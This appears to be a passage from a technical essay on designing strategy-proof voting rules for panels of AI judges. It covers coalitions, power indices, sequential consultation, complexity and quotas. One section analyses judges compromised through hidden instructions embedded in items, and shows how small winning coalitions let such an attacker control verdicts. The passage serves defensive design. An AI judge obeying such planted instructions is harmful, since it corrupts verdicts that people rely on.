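Any two of these coalitions overlap, and 128 of the 256 sets of voters contain at least one of them, so the list has Moulin's property. Swapping voter 6 in {2, 3, 6} with voter 7 in {3, 4, 7} produces {2, 3, 7} and {3, 4, 6}. Both new sets lose because their complements win. The complement of {2, 3, 7} is {1, 4, 5, 6, 8}, which is on the list, and the complement of {3, 4, 6} is {1, 2, 5, 7, 8}, which contains the listed coalition {1, 2, 7}. The swap turns two winning coalitions into two losing ones, so no weights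 can represent the rule.

The trade also shows that voter 6 is worth more than voter 7 alongside voters 2 and 3 but less alongside voters 3 and 4, which a single number per voter cannot express. A vote's worth also depends on the other votes in the nine-judge rule, since a group that already has its majority gains nothing from a third vote.

Rules without weights first appear with six judges, and they soon outnumber the others. The table again counts types of rule.

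| Judges | Types of neutral, strategy-proof rule | Types that weights can describe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 30 | 21 |
| 7 | 716 | 135 |
| 8 | 6,001,501 | 2,470 |

The middle column comes from OEIS's *A008840* up to seven judges and from Pawelski and Szepietowski for eight. The last column uses the count of regular rules in Knuth (2005), *A109456*. A rule is regular if the judges can be ranked so that replacing a member of a winning coalition with a higher-ranked judge never makes it lose. Every weighted rule is regular, because the weights supply the ranking. According to Knuth's entry, the counts of regular and weighted rules agree up to eight judges and then diverge. So for panels of up to eight, a rule without weights always fails through the kind of one-for-one trade between two winning coalitions shown above. From nine judges on, some regular rules have no weights.

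### Even panels

A panel of four can use majority rule only by ignoring one judge or by letting one judge break ties. A designer with six judges has a more balanced option. Under this rule any four judges win, and ten of the 20 sets of three win as well:

{1, 2, 6}, {2, 3, 6}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5}, {1, 3, 5}

With judges 1 to 5 in a circle and judge 6 in the middle, each winning triple on the list consists of two neighbours on the circle and either judge 6 or the judge opposite them. Neighbours 1 and 2, for example, win with judge 6 or judge 4, so the panel accepts if judges 1, 2 and 4 vote accept and judges 3, 5 and 6 vote reject. Every three-three split has exactly one winner because exactly one of its two triples is on the list.

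All six judges have the same role, though the drawing makes judge 6 look special. The list of triples stays the same if the circle is rotated, or if judges 5 and 6 trade places and, at the same time, judges 1 and 4 trade places. Combining these moves can carry any judge to any position. Harper (2026) derives the rule from arithmetic modulo 5 in *Permutation groups, derangements and connections*, and Dhar and colleagues report that Loeb and Conway named it "Icos".

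No assignment of weights to the judges reproduces this rule. Each of the ten winning triples would need more than half of the panel's total weight. But each judge belongs to five of those triples, so the triples' weights would add up to five times the panel's total. The average triple would then have exactly half of the total, so they could not all have more than half.

If all six judges are independent and equally accurate, the rule gives the right verdict exactly as often as a majority vote among five of them, so the sixth judge adds no accuracy. The rule may still be useful if six judges are already in place and the designer has no reason to drop or promote any of them.

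Dhar and colleagues asked which panel sizes allow every judge to have equal power under a neutral, monotone rule that never ties. For more than one judge, equal power on the Shapley–Shubik index is possible exactly when the number of judges is not a power of 2. Equal power on the Banzhaf index is possible for every number of judges except 2, 4 and 8.

The case of four judges shows where the obstacle comes from. If no judge wins alone, exactly three of the six pairs win. These pairs have six places in total, which four judges cannot share equally. With six judges, the ten winning triples have 30 places, so each judge can have five. With eight judges, the 35 winning sets of four have 140 places, which again cannot be shared equally. Unequal shares in coalitions of one size could in principle be offset in coalitions of another, so the full proof has to consider coalitions of every size.

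For the Shapley–Shubik index, the proof is a neat argument about odd and even numbers. Let wₖ be the number of winning coalitions of size k that contain a given judge. Dhar and colleagues show that this judge has an index of 1/n exactly when

2 × (w₁/C(n−1, 0) + w₂/C(n−1, 1) + … + wₙ/C(n−1, n−1)) = n + 1

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n − 1. If n is a power of 2, all of these binomial coefficients are odd. Multiplying both sides by all of them clears the fractions and leaves an even number on the left and an odd number on the right, so no rule can satisfy the equation. For even panels whose size is not a power of 2, they construct a rule in which every judge belongs to the same number of winning coalitions of each size, and this equalises both indices.

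The Banzhaf index is less restrictive because it depends only on the total number of winning coalitions that contain a judge. If that number is w, the index is w/2ⁿ⁻² − 1. In the four-judge rule above, judge 1 belongs to seven winning coalitions and each of the others to five, which gives 7/4 − 1 = 3/4 and 5/4 − 1 = 1/4, as before. With 16 judges, a surplus of winning coalitions of one size can make up for a shortage of another, and Dhar and colleagues cite a 1995 construction by Meyerowitz that achieves this for 16 and all higher powers of 2. They rule out eight judges case by case.

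### Equal roles and Isbell's conjecture

Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule equitable if all judges have the same role, meaning that for any two judges, some rearrangement of the panel moves the first into the second's place without changing the verdict, however the judges vote. Majority rule, the nine-judge rule and the six-judge rule are all equitable, but dictatorship is not. Every equitable rule gives all judges equal power under both indices, but some rules that give all judges equal power are not equitable.

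Anonymity is much stronger, since it requires that every rearrangement of the judges leave the verdict unchanged. Bartholdi and colleagues show that less symmetry can be enough to force majority rule. For most panel sizes, it is enough that any ordered pair of judges can take the place of any other ordered pair without changing the verdict. If the same holds for ordered groups of six, majority rule follows for every odd panel size.

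Majority rule is equitable for any panel with an odd number of judges. Even panels are harder, and nobody knows exactly which sizes allow an equitable rule. The basic obstacle is a rearrangement that preserves the rule and moves the judges around in closed loops of even length. If the judges in each loop alternate between accept and reject, moving everyone one step along swaps the accepting and rejecting sides. Since the rearrangement preserves the rule, both sides must win or both must lose, which a neutral rule doesn't allow.

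J. R. Isbell conjectured in 1960 that, for each odd number b, no equitable rule exists for 2ᵃ × b judges once a is large enough. In November 2026, Harper described the conjecture as still open. Bereczky settled the cases b = 1 and b = 3. No equitable rule exists for 2, 4, 8 or any higher power of 2, and one exists for 6 judges but not for 12, 24 or 48. A panel of 12 can therefore give its judges equal power by both indices but not identical roles. Harper also describes a family of even-sized panels that do have equitable rules. These panels have q + 1 judges, where q is a prime power that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the smallest sizes are 6, 10, 14 and 18.

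### Small winning coalitions and compromised judges

An attacker may control some of the judges, for example through hidden instructions in the item that certain models obey. Strategy-proofness does not protect against this, because a compromised judge votes for the verdict the attacker wants. If the compromised judges form a winning coalition, the attacker decides every verdict. Otherwise, the remaining judges can still decide the verdict by agreeing.

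By this measure, simple majority is the safest rule in the class for an odd panel. Under any other neutral, strategy-proof rule, some group of fewer than half the judges can outvote the rest. On an even panel, every rule in the class lets one side win each equal split, so half the judges can be enough. Adding a sixth judge to a panel of five therefore does not raise the maximum number an attacker could need, which stays at three.

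Equitable rules can be far more exposed to small coalitions. Bartholdi and colleagues describe one in which the judges form a square grid. If all the judges in some row and some column agree, their view is the verdict, and otherwise the majority decides. Two such coalitions can never demand opposite verdicts, because the row of one crosses the column of the other and they share a judge. With n judges, such a coalition has 2√n − 1 members. Under repeated majorities of three, in which groups of three form larger groups of three, a coalition of about n^0.63 members can win.

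| Judges | Simple majority | Repeated majorities of three | Row and column | Lower bound for equitable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 81 | 41 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 729 | 365 | 64 | 53 | 27 |

The last column reflects a theorem by Bartholdi and colleagues that every winning coalition of an equitable rule has at least √n members. The idea is easiest to see when the judges sit in a circle and rotating the circle never changes a verdict. Any two winning coalitions share a judge, so a winning coalition overlaps each of its n rotated copies. Each rotation therefore moves some member of the coalition to another member's seat, or back to its own. A coalition of s members has only s² such pairs of member and seat, and each pair matches only one rotation, so s² is at least n.

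Some rules come very close to the bound. For seven judges, the bound requires each set in the list to have at least three members. The triples {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 6, 7} and {1, 3, 7} form a list with Moulin's property, and any two of them share exactly one judge. Each of these triples can thus overrule the other four judges, even though all seven judges have the same role.

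Bartholdi and colleagues also claim that winning coalitions of about 2√n are possible for every panel size. In their proof, the judges sit in a circle and the longest unbroken run of identical votes decides, with majority rule if no run is strictly the longest. As worded, this rule is not monotone. If accept has the longest run, an extra accept vote can lengthen another accept run until the two tie, and majority rule may then give reject. Comparing the longest accept run with the longest reject run, and using majority rule only if those two tie, fixes this for odd panels.

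A small winning coalition is most dangerous when its members are likely to fail together. Suppose a designer runs five models with the same five prompts and arranges the 25 judges in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. An attacker who compromises one model and one prompt controls the nine judges in that row and column. Under the grid rule, those nine decide every verdict even if the other 16 all disagree, whereas under simple majority the 16 would win. Nine judges failing at random would be much less of a threat, because only 25 of the roughly two million possible sets of nine consist of a full row and a full column.

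Majority rule offers less protection on close items. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that a group of order √n can usually swing a majority vote too if the other voters are equally likely to vote either way. If five of 25 judges are compromised and the other 20 vote by coin toss, the attacker gets the result it wants about 87% of the time. With nine compromised judges, the figure is about 99%. The grid rule lacks the protection that majority rule provides on clear items, where the honest judges mostly agree.

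Grouping can also limit the damage when judges in the same group tend to fail together. In the earlier example of nine judges from three model families, suppose an attacker controls all three judges in one family and the other six vote by coin toss. The attacker prevails 89% of the time under simple majority but 75% under majority of majorities, because the captured family has only one of the three group votes. If the attacker instead controls two judges in each of two families, those four judges determine the outcome under majority of majorities, but the five honest judges can still outvote them under simple majority.

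## Consulting the judges in sequence

A panel that uses a list of winning coalitions can collect every vote and then look for a listed coalition whose members agree. But each vote from a language model costs money, and on many items some votes cannot affect the verdict. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou propose another way to run the same rules, which they call sequential unanimity rules. The panel consults groups of judges in a fixed order and adopts the view of the first group whose members all agree.

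### A panel of seven

Their main example is a hiring committee of seven professors of three ranks, and it works just as well with AI judges. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are large models with a weight of 4 each, judges 3 and 4 are medium-sized models with a weight of 2 each, and judges 5, 6 and 7 are small models with a weight of 1 each. The total is 15, so a verdict needs 8. There are 15 minimal winning coalitions:

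- {1, 2}
- {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}
- twelve coalitions made up of one large model, one medium-sized model and two small ones, such as {1, 3, 5, 6}

The panel can reach the same verdicts by consulting {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7} in that order. If judges 1 and 2 agree, their combined weight of 8 settles the verdict. If they disagree, the score is 4 to 4, and judges 3 and 4 decide if they agree, because their votes bring one side to 8. If they disagree too, the score is 6 to 6 and the panel turns to judges 5 and 6. If those two also split, the score is 7 to 7 and judge 7 decides.

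### Why these rules are neutral and strategy-proof

A sequential unanimity rule uses a sequence of different groups of judges, S₁, S₂, …, S_K, the last of which contains a single judge, called the backstop. The verdict is the shared vote of the first unanimous group. A judge may belong to several groups but casts the same vote in each. Because a group of one is always unanimous, there is always a verdict.

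These rules are neutral because reversing every vote does not change which groups are unanimous. The same group therefore decides, and its verdict is reversed.

These rules are strategy-proof. Suppose a judge wants reject and votes reject, but the panel accepts. The group that decided was unanimous for accept, so it does not include this judge. If the judge voted accept instead, earlier groups without the judge would still be split, and earlier groups with the judge would either still be split or become unanimous for accept. The first unanimous group would therefore be either an earlier group that now accepts or the same group as before, and the panel would accept in both cases. The same argument works with the verdicts exchanged.

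The proof puts no condition on how the groups overlap, so a designer can write down any groups in any order, end with a single judge, and be sure that the rule is neutral and strategy-proof. A designer who uses a list of coalitions instead has to check Moulin's property first.

### From coalitions to a sequence

Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou's Algorithm 1 turns any list with Moulin's property into an equivalent sequence:

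1. Choose any judge as the backstop, and remove every coalition that contains it.
2. Choose a group of judges that (i) has at least two members, (ii) is contained in some remaining coalition without being the whole of it, and (iii) shares a member with every coalition removed so far. Then remove every remaining coalition that contains this group.
3. Repeat step 2 until no group meets the three criteria.
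4. Write down the remaining coalitions in any order, then the chosen groups with the latest first, and then the backstop.

In step 2, the designer may not choose a group that meets the criteria if it contains a smaller group that also meets them. Otherwise the smaller group could come earlier in the sequence, and the larger group would then never decide anything, because it splits whenever the smaller one does.

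With judge 7 as the backstop for the panel of seven, the eight of the 15 coalitions that contain judge 7 are removed, leaving seven. The group {5, 6} meets the criteria, since it lies inside {1, 3, 5, 6} and each of the eight removed coalitions contains judge 5 or judge 6. Choosing it removes four more coalitions and leaves {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. The group {3, 4} comes next, since it lies inside {1, 3, 4} and all twelve removed coalitions contain judge 3 or judge 4. Only {1, 2} then remains, and no smaller group of two or more judges fits inside it, so the algorithm stops. The result is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7}.

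Criterion (iii) makes the sequence equivalent to the list. Suppose every member of a listed coalition C votes to accept. Some group in the sequence lies inside C, because C either stayed on the list to the end or was removed along with a group or backstop that it contains. That group is unanimous for accept. Every earlier group in the sequence shares a member with C. This follows from Moulin's property if the earlier group is a listed coalition, and from criterion (iii) if the designer chose it after removing C. Each earlier group therefore contains at least one vote to accept and cannot be unanimous for reject, so the first unanimous group must be unanimous for accept.

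Other choices give different sequences for the same rule. With judge 4 as the backstop, Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou obtain {1, 2}, {3, 5, 7}, {3, 6, 7}, {3, 5, 6}, {4}. With judge 2 as the backstop, no group meets the criteria in step 2, and the sequence is seven of the original coalitions followed by judge 2.

The algorithm helps less with rules that have no clear hierarchy. For simple majority among five judges, it turns ten coalitions into five groups: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, but it is simpler to count votes until one side has three. For the irregular eight-judge rule that no weights can describe, Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou give two sequences of ten groups each. One sequence has judge 5 as the backstop but still includes {1, 3, 5, 6} and {1, 3, 5, 7}, which step 1 should have removed. Without them, eight groups are enough to replace the 15 coalitions.

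It is not known whether Algorithm 1 can ever produce a group that could be deleted without changing the rule. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou prove that this cannot happen if each new group also never lies inside a coalition removed with an earlier group. One of their two sequences for the eight-judge rule does not meet this condition. With judge 8 as the backstop, they choose {1, 3} and then {1, 2}, which lies inside {1, 2, 3}, a coalition already removed with {1, 3}. Deleting any group from that sequence would still change the rule, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

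### From a sequence to coalitions

Algorithm 2 does the reverse, building the list from the sequence of groups. It is simplest when no judge belongs to more than one group. A group decides the verdict only if every earlier group has split, so the winning side includes the whole deciding group and at least one judge from each earlier group. To build the list, the designer takes each group in turn and combines it with one judge from every earlier group, in every possible way.

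| Group | Coalitions it adds | Number |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | {1, 2} | 1 |
| {3, 4} | judges 3 and 4, with judge 1 or 2 | 2 |
| {5, 6} | judges 5 and 6, with one of judges 1 and 2 and one of judges 3 and 4 | 4 |
| {7} | judge 7, with one judge from each of the three pairs | 8 |

These are the 15 coalitions in the original list. The number roughly doubles with each extra pair, so a panel of 21 judges arranged as ten pairs and a backstop has 2,047 minimal winning coalitions, and a sequence of 11 groups describes all of them.

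If groups overlap, some of these combinations contain others, and the full version of Algorithm 2 leaves out the redundant ones. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou prove that the resulting list has Moulin's property and gives the same verdicts as the sequence.

The two algorithms together give a second characterization: the neutral, strategy-proof rules are exactly the sequential unanimity rules. By Moulin's theorem, every neutral, strategy-proof rule has a list of minimal winning coalitions, and Algorithm 1 turns that list into a sequence. Algorithm 2 turns every sequence that ends in a single judge into a list with Moulin's property, so every such sequence gives a neutral, strategy-proof rule. A rule can have many sequences but only one list of minimal winning coalitions, so running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 always returns the original list.

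### How many judges the panel consults

The panel of seven always consults judges 1 and 2. If every vote is an independent coin toss, each pair splits half the time. The panel then needs judges 3 and 4 on half of all items, judges 5 and 6 on a quarter, and judge 7 on an eighth. The average number of judges consulted is

2 + 2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/8 = 3.625

or about 52% of the panel. The price is some delay, since the panel may need up to four rounds of votes. The average is 1.875 rounds.

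The sequence greatly affects the saving but never changes a verdict. The figures below assume that the panel consults each group in full and reuses any votes it already has.

| Sequence for the same rule | Average number of judges consulted |
|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7} | 3.625 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 5, 7}, {3, 6, 7}, {3, 5, 6}, {4} | 4.125 |
| {1, 3, 5, 7}, {1, 3, 5, 6}, {1, 4, 5, 7}, {1, 4, 5, 6}, {1, 3, 6, 7}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 4, 6, 7}, {2} | 6.1875 |

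Much of the saving comes from the unequal weights. Under simple majority, a panel of seven needs at least four votes to reach a verdict. Even if it consults the judges one at a time and stops as soon as four agree, it needs 5.8 votes on average when the votes are coin tosses.

Consulting the judges in sequence may also save a smaller percentage of the money than of the votes, because the judges with the most weight are probably the most expensive models. If each judge's cost is proportional to its weight, consulting all seven costs 15 units, and consulting them in sequence costs 10.625 units on average. That saves 29% of the cost, compared with 48% of the votes.

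Real judges agree more often than coin tosses do, which usually makes the sequence shorter. If a is the probability that the first pair splits, b the probability that the first two pairs both split, and c the probability that all three do, the average number of judges consulted is 2 + 2a + 2b + c. If each judge independently votes accept with 90% probability, a pair splits 18% of the time and the average falls to 2.43.

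The panel also consults more judges on average when disagreements fall on the same items, because an item that splits the first pair is then more likely to split the next. Suppose all seven judges agree on 80% of items and vote by coin toss on the other 20%. Each pair then splits on 10% of items, and the panel consults 2.33 judges on average. If each pair split on 10% of items independently of the other pairs, the average would be 2.22.

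A designer can sometimes use these patterns to consult even fewer judges. Judges 5, 6 and 7 have the same role, so any two of them can form the third group. Choosing the two that agree most often makes it less likely that the panel will need the remaining judge.

But a short sequence is not a sign of a good panel. If judges 1 and 2 are copies of one model and always vote alike, the panel never consults anyone else, and that model decides every item. It would still decide every item if the panel collected all seven votes, since the two judges' combined weight of 8 always wins. Consulting the judges in sequence only makes the problem easier to see, because the log contains no votes from the other five judges.

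### The cost of checking a long list

A designer who starts from a list of coalitions has to make sure that it has Moulin's property. Checking that every two coalitions share a judge is easy, since the number of comparisons grows only with the square of the list's length. The hard part is ruling out profiles that leave the panel without a verdict.

The direct method is to check every profile, as in the counting test described earlier. According to *Experimental algorithms for the dualization problem*, this takes a number of steps proportional to 2ⁿ for n judges. The panel of seven has only 128 profiles, and a panel of 20 has about a million, which is still manageable, but a panel of 40 has about a trillion. For rules like simple majority, the list grows almost as quickly as the number of profiles, so the designer would struggle to write it down long before checking it became a problem. The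 difficult cases therefore have many judges and a fairly short list.

Computer scientists therefore measure the number of steps a test takes against the size of the list, N. They call two lists dual if each consists of the minimal sets that share a member with every coalition in the other. A list has Moulin's property if it is its own dual. The question is whether an algorithm can test for this property in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of N steps.

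The best known algorithm, published by Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan in 1996, tests whether two lists are dual in a number of steps equal to N raised to a power of order log N / log log N. This exponent grows without limit, so the running time is not polynomial, but it grows so slowly that the algorithm is far faster than an exponential one. Such running times are called quasi-polynomial. Polyméris and Riquelme (2013) apply this result to simple games in *On the Complexity of the Decisive Problem*. Other researchers had conjectured that testing whether a simple game is decisive was coNP-complete, which would make it one of the hardest problems in coNP. Polyméris and Riquelme point out that a quasi-polynomial algorithm makes this very unlikely.

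Two papers from October 2026 confirm that nobody has improved on the 1996 algorithm and partly explain why. In *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026) prove that no polynomial-time test for duality exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is the standard assumption that 3SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Under it, the exponent in the running time must grow at least as fast as √(log N / log log N), which still leaves a gap between the lower bound and the best algorithm. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, found the original proof, and the three researchers reconstructed and revised it.

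Their theorem concerns pairs of lists, but it also applies to Moulin's property. To check whether two lists are dual, we can add two new judges, y and z. We put y into every coalition on one list and z into every coalition on the other, then combine the lists and add the coalition {y, z}. The combined list has Moulin's property exactly when the two original lists are dual, so a fast test for Moulin's property would also give a fast test for duality.

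Elbassioni (2026), in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, shows without any such assumption that Fredman and Khachiyan's two algorithms are not polynomial. On families of lists specially constructed as worst cases, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of N. But Elbassioni notes that in practice both algorithms run much faster than their theoretical limits suggest.

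Weighted rules avoid the difficulty. Polyméris and Riquelme show that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a list describes a weighted rule with Moulin's property. If the designer already has the weights, as in the panel of seven, checking that they are whole numbers with an odd total is enough.

A designer can also use the two algorithms to test a list. Algorithm 2 always produces a valid list, so if a list changes after passing through both algorithms, it was faulty. For example, with judge 4 as the backstop, Algorithm 1 turns the faulty list from earlier, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, into the sequence {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {4}. Judge 4 decides only if both pairs split, so its side must also include either judge 1 or both judges 2 and 3. Algorithm 2 therefore returns the original three coalitions and the missing one, {2, 3, 4}. This test cannot be fast on every list, or it would contradict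 the theorem by Kobayashi and colleagues. The simplest way to avoid a slow test is to start from a sequence, which needs no check.

### Hidden and visible votes

The proof of strategy-proofness assumes that a judge's vote cannot influence the other votes. This is true if each judge sees only the item. A judge that knows the sequence can also infer something about the earlier votes from being consulted. Judge 3, for example, can infer that judges 1 and 2 disagreed, but not which of them voted accept. This does not affect the proof. Judge 3 votes only when the first two disagree, so its vote is the same whichever way they split, and judge 1 faces a fixed set of votes, as it would if all the judges voted at once.

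The situation changes if later judges can see earlier votes, for instance because the software adds them to the prompt. Suppose judge 1 votes first and its preferred verdict is accept. Judge 2 always votes the opposite way to judge 1, as a model might if instructed to play devil's advocate, and judges 3 and 4 always vote with judge 2. If judge 1 votes accept, the other three vote reject and the panel rejects. If judge 1 votes reject, the other three vote accept and the panel accepts, so judge 1 gets its preferred verdict only by voting against it.

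The voting rule is unchanged and still strategy-proof as a function from votes to verdicts. But the other judges can now base their votes on judge 1's, so an honest vote is no longer judge 1's best choice against every strategy they could use.

Voting honestly is still a judge's best reply when the other judges vote honestly. If the others vote for the verdicts they prefer whatever earlier votes they see, judge 1 cannot influence them and so cannot gain from a false vote. Schummer and Velez (2019), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, prove that for every strategy-proof rule and every order of voting, there is an equilibrium in which everyone is truthful even when earlier reports are visible.

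They also ask when every equilibrium leads to the truthful outcome. For a fixed order of voting, this needs two conditions. The first is that the rule is non-bossy, meaning nobody can affect others' welfare by a false report without affecting their own. With two verdicts and no indifference, every rule meets this condition, because any change in the verdict affects every judge. The second is that knowing some judges' preferences never completely rules out any preference another judge might have. A panel with two copies of the same model could break this condition, because one copy's preference would reveal the other's. In an example from Schummer and Velez, a good is divided among four people whose preferences are linked in this way, and there is an equilibrium where one person is strictly better off lying.

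An equilibrium is a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness, because it depends on what each judge expects of the others. A designer who wants to show votes to later judges, perhaps so that they can consider earlier arguments, may still want honest voting to be each judge's best strategy whatever the others do. Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, identify exactly when this is possible. Their condition, reaction-proofness, requires an honest vote to do at least as well as a false one whenever another judge can learn about the vote and respond to it, however that judge responds.

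The panel of seven can meet this condition even if it reveals some votes. Suppose the two judges in each pair vote without seeing each other's votes, and the panel then shows both votes to the later judges. Judge 1 wants accept. If judge 2 votes accept, an honest vote makes the panel accept immediately. If judge 2 votes reject, a false vote makes the panel reject immediately, while an honest vote leaves the decision to the later judges. So judge 1 never does better by lying, whatever the later judges do. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, and judge 7's vote decides the outcome if the panel gets that far.

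This protection depends on the groups being pairs. If two judges in a group of three disagree, the group is split however the third one votes. Later judges can still see the third judge's vote and react to it, so that judge may gain by voting falsely. The sequence {1, 2}, {3, 5, 7}, {3, 6, 7}, {3, 5, 6}, {4} gives the same verdicts as the sequence of pairs when all votes are hidden, but it loses the protection if the panel reveals each group's votes to later judges. The sequence of pairs also loses it if judge 2 can see judge 1's vote before voting and later judges can see both, as in the example of the devil's advocate. Hiding every vote until the panel has a verdict avoids these problems for any sequence.

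## Vetoes, quotas and abstentions

Moulin's theorem covers only neutral rules, which treat accept and reject alike, and many panels have reason to treat them differently. Ullah and Serwadda's committee, for example, requires unanimity to accept because a wrong accept is worse than a wrong reject. A neutral rule requires the same support for either verdict, so it cannot reflect this difference. But a designer can give up neutrality and still keep strategy-proofness.

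### Voting by committees

If judges never abstain, any monotone rule is strategy-proof, whether or not it is neutral. Both verdicts are possible only if the full panel can secure acceptance and the empty set cannot. Economists call these rules "voting by committees", where a "committee" is the whole collection of sets of judges that can secure acceptance, not a group of judges.

None of these rules, neutral or not, can overturn a unanimous vote. Lahiri and Pramanik (2017), in *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives*, prove this by changing one vote at a time. If the panel accepts for some set of votes and the judges that voted reject switch to accept one by one, monotonicity keeps the verdict at accept. The panel therefore also accepts when all five judges vote accept. So dropping neutrality doesn't help a designer who distrusts unanimous votes.

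If the rule is also anonymous, only the number of accept votes matters, and the panel accepts when that number reaches a fixed quota. On a panel of five judges, a quota of five gives every judge a veto over acceptance, and a quota of one lets any judge accept an item alone. Only a quota of three is neutral.

### What each quota costs

Suppose that five judges make independent errors. Each passes a bad item 20% of the time and fails a good one 10% of the time. If all five must accept, a bad item gets through only when every judge misses the fault, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. But a good item survives only with probability 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, so the panel rejects 41.0% of good items. The other quotas lie between this extreme and its opposite:

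| Accept votes required | Bad items accepted | Good items rejected | Judges who can force accept | Judges who can force reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 0.001% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 26.3% | 0.046% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.86% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.67% | 8.1% | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 41.0% | 5 | 1 |

If the judges tend to miss the same faults, more bad items pass under unanimity than the last row suggests.

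The best quota depends on how harmful a wrong accept is relative to a wrong reject, and on how common bad items are. If half of all items are bad, raising the quota from three to four is worthwhile when a wrong accept does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a wrong reject. Raising it from four to five is worthwhile only when a wrong accept does more than 51 times as much harm. The second threshold is so high because quotas of four and five give different results only for items with exactly four accept votes, and a good item is 51 times as likely as a bad one to get exactly four. If only one item in ten is bad, the thresholds rise to about 13 and 461.

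Unanimity is therefore a rather extreme response when one kind of error is worse than the other. It may still suit a database where a silent error does great harm and a review takes little effort, but a quota of four is worth considering first.

A designer can also give one judge a veto, so that the panel accepts only if a majority that includes judge 1 accepts. With the same error rates, this rule accepts 3.6% of bad items and rejects 10.3% of good ones. A quota of four has lower rates of both errors. A veto for one judge makes sense only if that judge is more accurate than the others or checks something they cannot, such as whether a query exposes personal data.

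Vetoes also matter for security, because under unanimity a single compromised judge can block every item. Unanimity is, however, very robust against an attacker who wants bad items accepted. If one of the five judges always votes accept, the panel passes 0.16% of bad items under unanimity and 18.1% under majority. If that judge always votes reject, majority rule rejects 5.2% of good items and unanimity rejects all of them. For any quota on a panel of five, the number of judges who can force an accept and the number who can force a reject add up to six, so a designer can make one attack harder only by making the other easier.

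### Judges that abstain

A judge may also return "unsure" or give no usable answer. The theory models this as indifference between the panel's two possible verdicts. Lahiri and Pramanik interpret abstentions in elections the same way, as well as votes for "none of the above", an option on Indian ballots.

When judges can abstain, a single collection of sets of judges no longer describes every strategy-proof rule. Suppose judges 1 and 2 on a five-judge panel vote accept. A majority rule rejects the item if the other three vote reject, but accepts it if they abstain. To tell whether the set {1, 2} secures acceptance, the designer therefore needs to know who abstained as well as who voted accept.

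Lahiri and Pramanik's general result uses a separate collection of sets for each group of judges that might vote, and conditions that link these collections. If too many judges abstain, the panel returns a default verdict. Larsson and Svensson had already solved the case of efficient rules, where the panel accepts whenever at least one judge wants to accept and none wants to reject. Lahiri and Pramanik drop the efficiency requirement because they think many indifferent voters should be able to affect the outcome. Their argument applies well to AI judges, since an efficient panel must accept an item that gets one accept vote and four "unsure" answers.

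They concede that their general rules are "not simple to describe". Basile and colleagues describe such rules in steps. In the simplest case, judge 1 decides unless it is indifferent, in which case judge 2 decides, and so on, with a fixed verdict if every judge is indifferent. In the general case, each step names a set of judges who may be indifferent and a collection of coalitions among the rest, and the first step that gives a definite verdict determines the outcome. This description covers every strategy-proof rule with two possible outcomes, even if the voters also rank alternatives that can never win.

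If "unsure" counts as halfway between reject and accept, a rule is still strategy-proof exactly when it is monotonic, meaning that moving one judge's answer towards accept never changes the verdict from accept to reject. Lahiri and Pramanik show that it is enough to check one kind of lie, in which a judge with a preference answers "unsure". Suppose a judge prefers accept, but the panel would reject if the judge voted accept and accept if it voted reject. If the panel accepts when the judge answers "unsure", the judge gains by giving that answer. If the panel rejects, a judge that prefers reject would gain by answering "unsure", because its honest vote would make the panel accept.

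### Why a quorum fails

A seemingly harmless quorum rule fails this test. Suppose a panel of five accepts an item if at least three judges vote and most of those votes are to accept, and otherwise rejects it. Two judges vote to accept, one votes to reject and two answer "unsure", so the panel accepts. If the judge who wants to reject answers "unsure" instead, only two votes remain, which is below the quorum, so the panel rejects. The judge could get the same result by giving an unreadable answer.

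Lahiri and Pramanik's result for anonymous rules shows how to repair this. The panel may return a default verdict when too many judges abstain. Otherwise it requires a certain number of accept votes, which may depend on how many judges vote. Each additional voter must either leave that number unchanged or raise it by one. If the default is reject, the panel may accept when only a quorum votes, but only if every vote is for accept. With a quorum of three, the designer could require three accept votes whether three, four or five judges vote, which is the same as requiring three accept votes and ignoring the quorum.

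Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020), in *Geometry of anonymous binary social choices that are strategy-proof*, draw the same rules as staircases on a grid, with the number of accept votes on one axis and reject votes on the other. The staircase separates the profiles that lead to accept from those that lead to reject. A designer can build it by choosing a verdict for one case at a time, starting with the case where nobody votes. If that verdict is reject, the panel must also reject whenever nobody votes accept, so the next undecided case has one accept vote and no reject votes. If it is accept, the next undecided case has one reject vote and no accept votes. The designer continues, adding an accept vote after each reject verdict and a reject vote after each accept verdict, until the votes would outnumber the judges.

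For five judges, this takes six decisions:

| The panel accepts if there are | The six decisions |
|---|---|
| at least three accept votes | reject, reject, reject, accept, accept, accept |
| more accept votes than reject votes | reject, accept, reject, accept, reject, accept |
| one or more accept votes and no reject votes | reject, accept, reject, reject, reject, reject |
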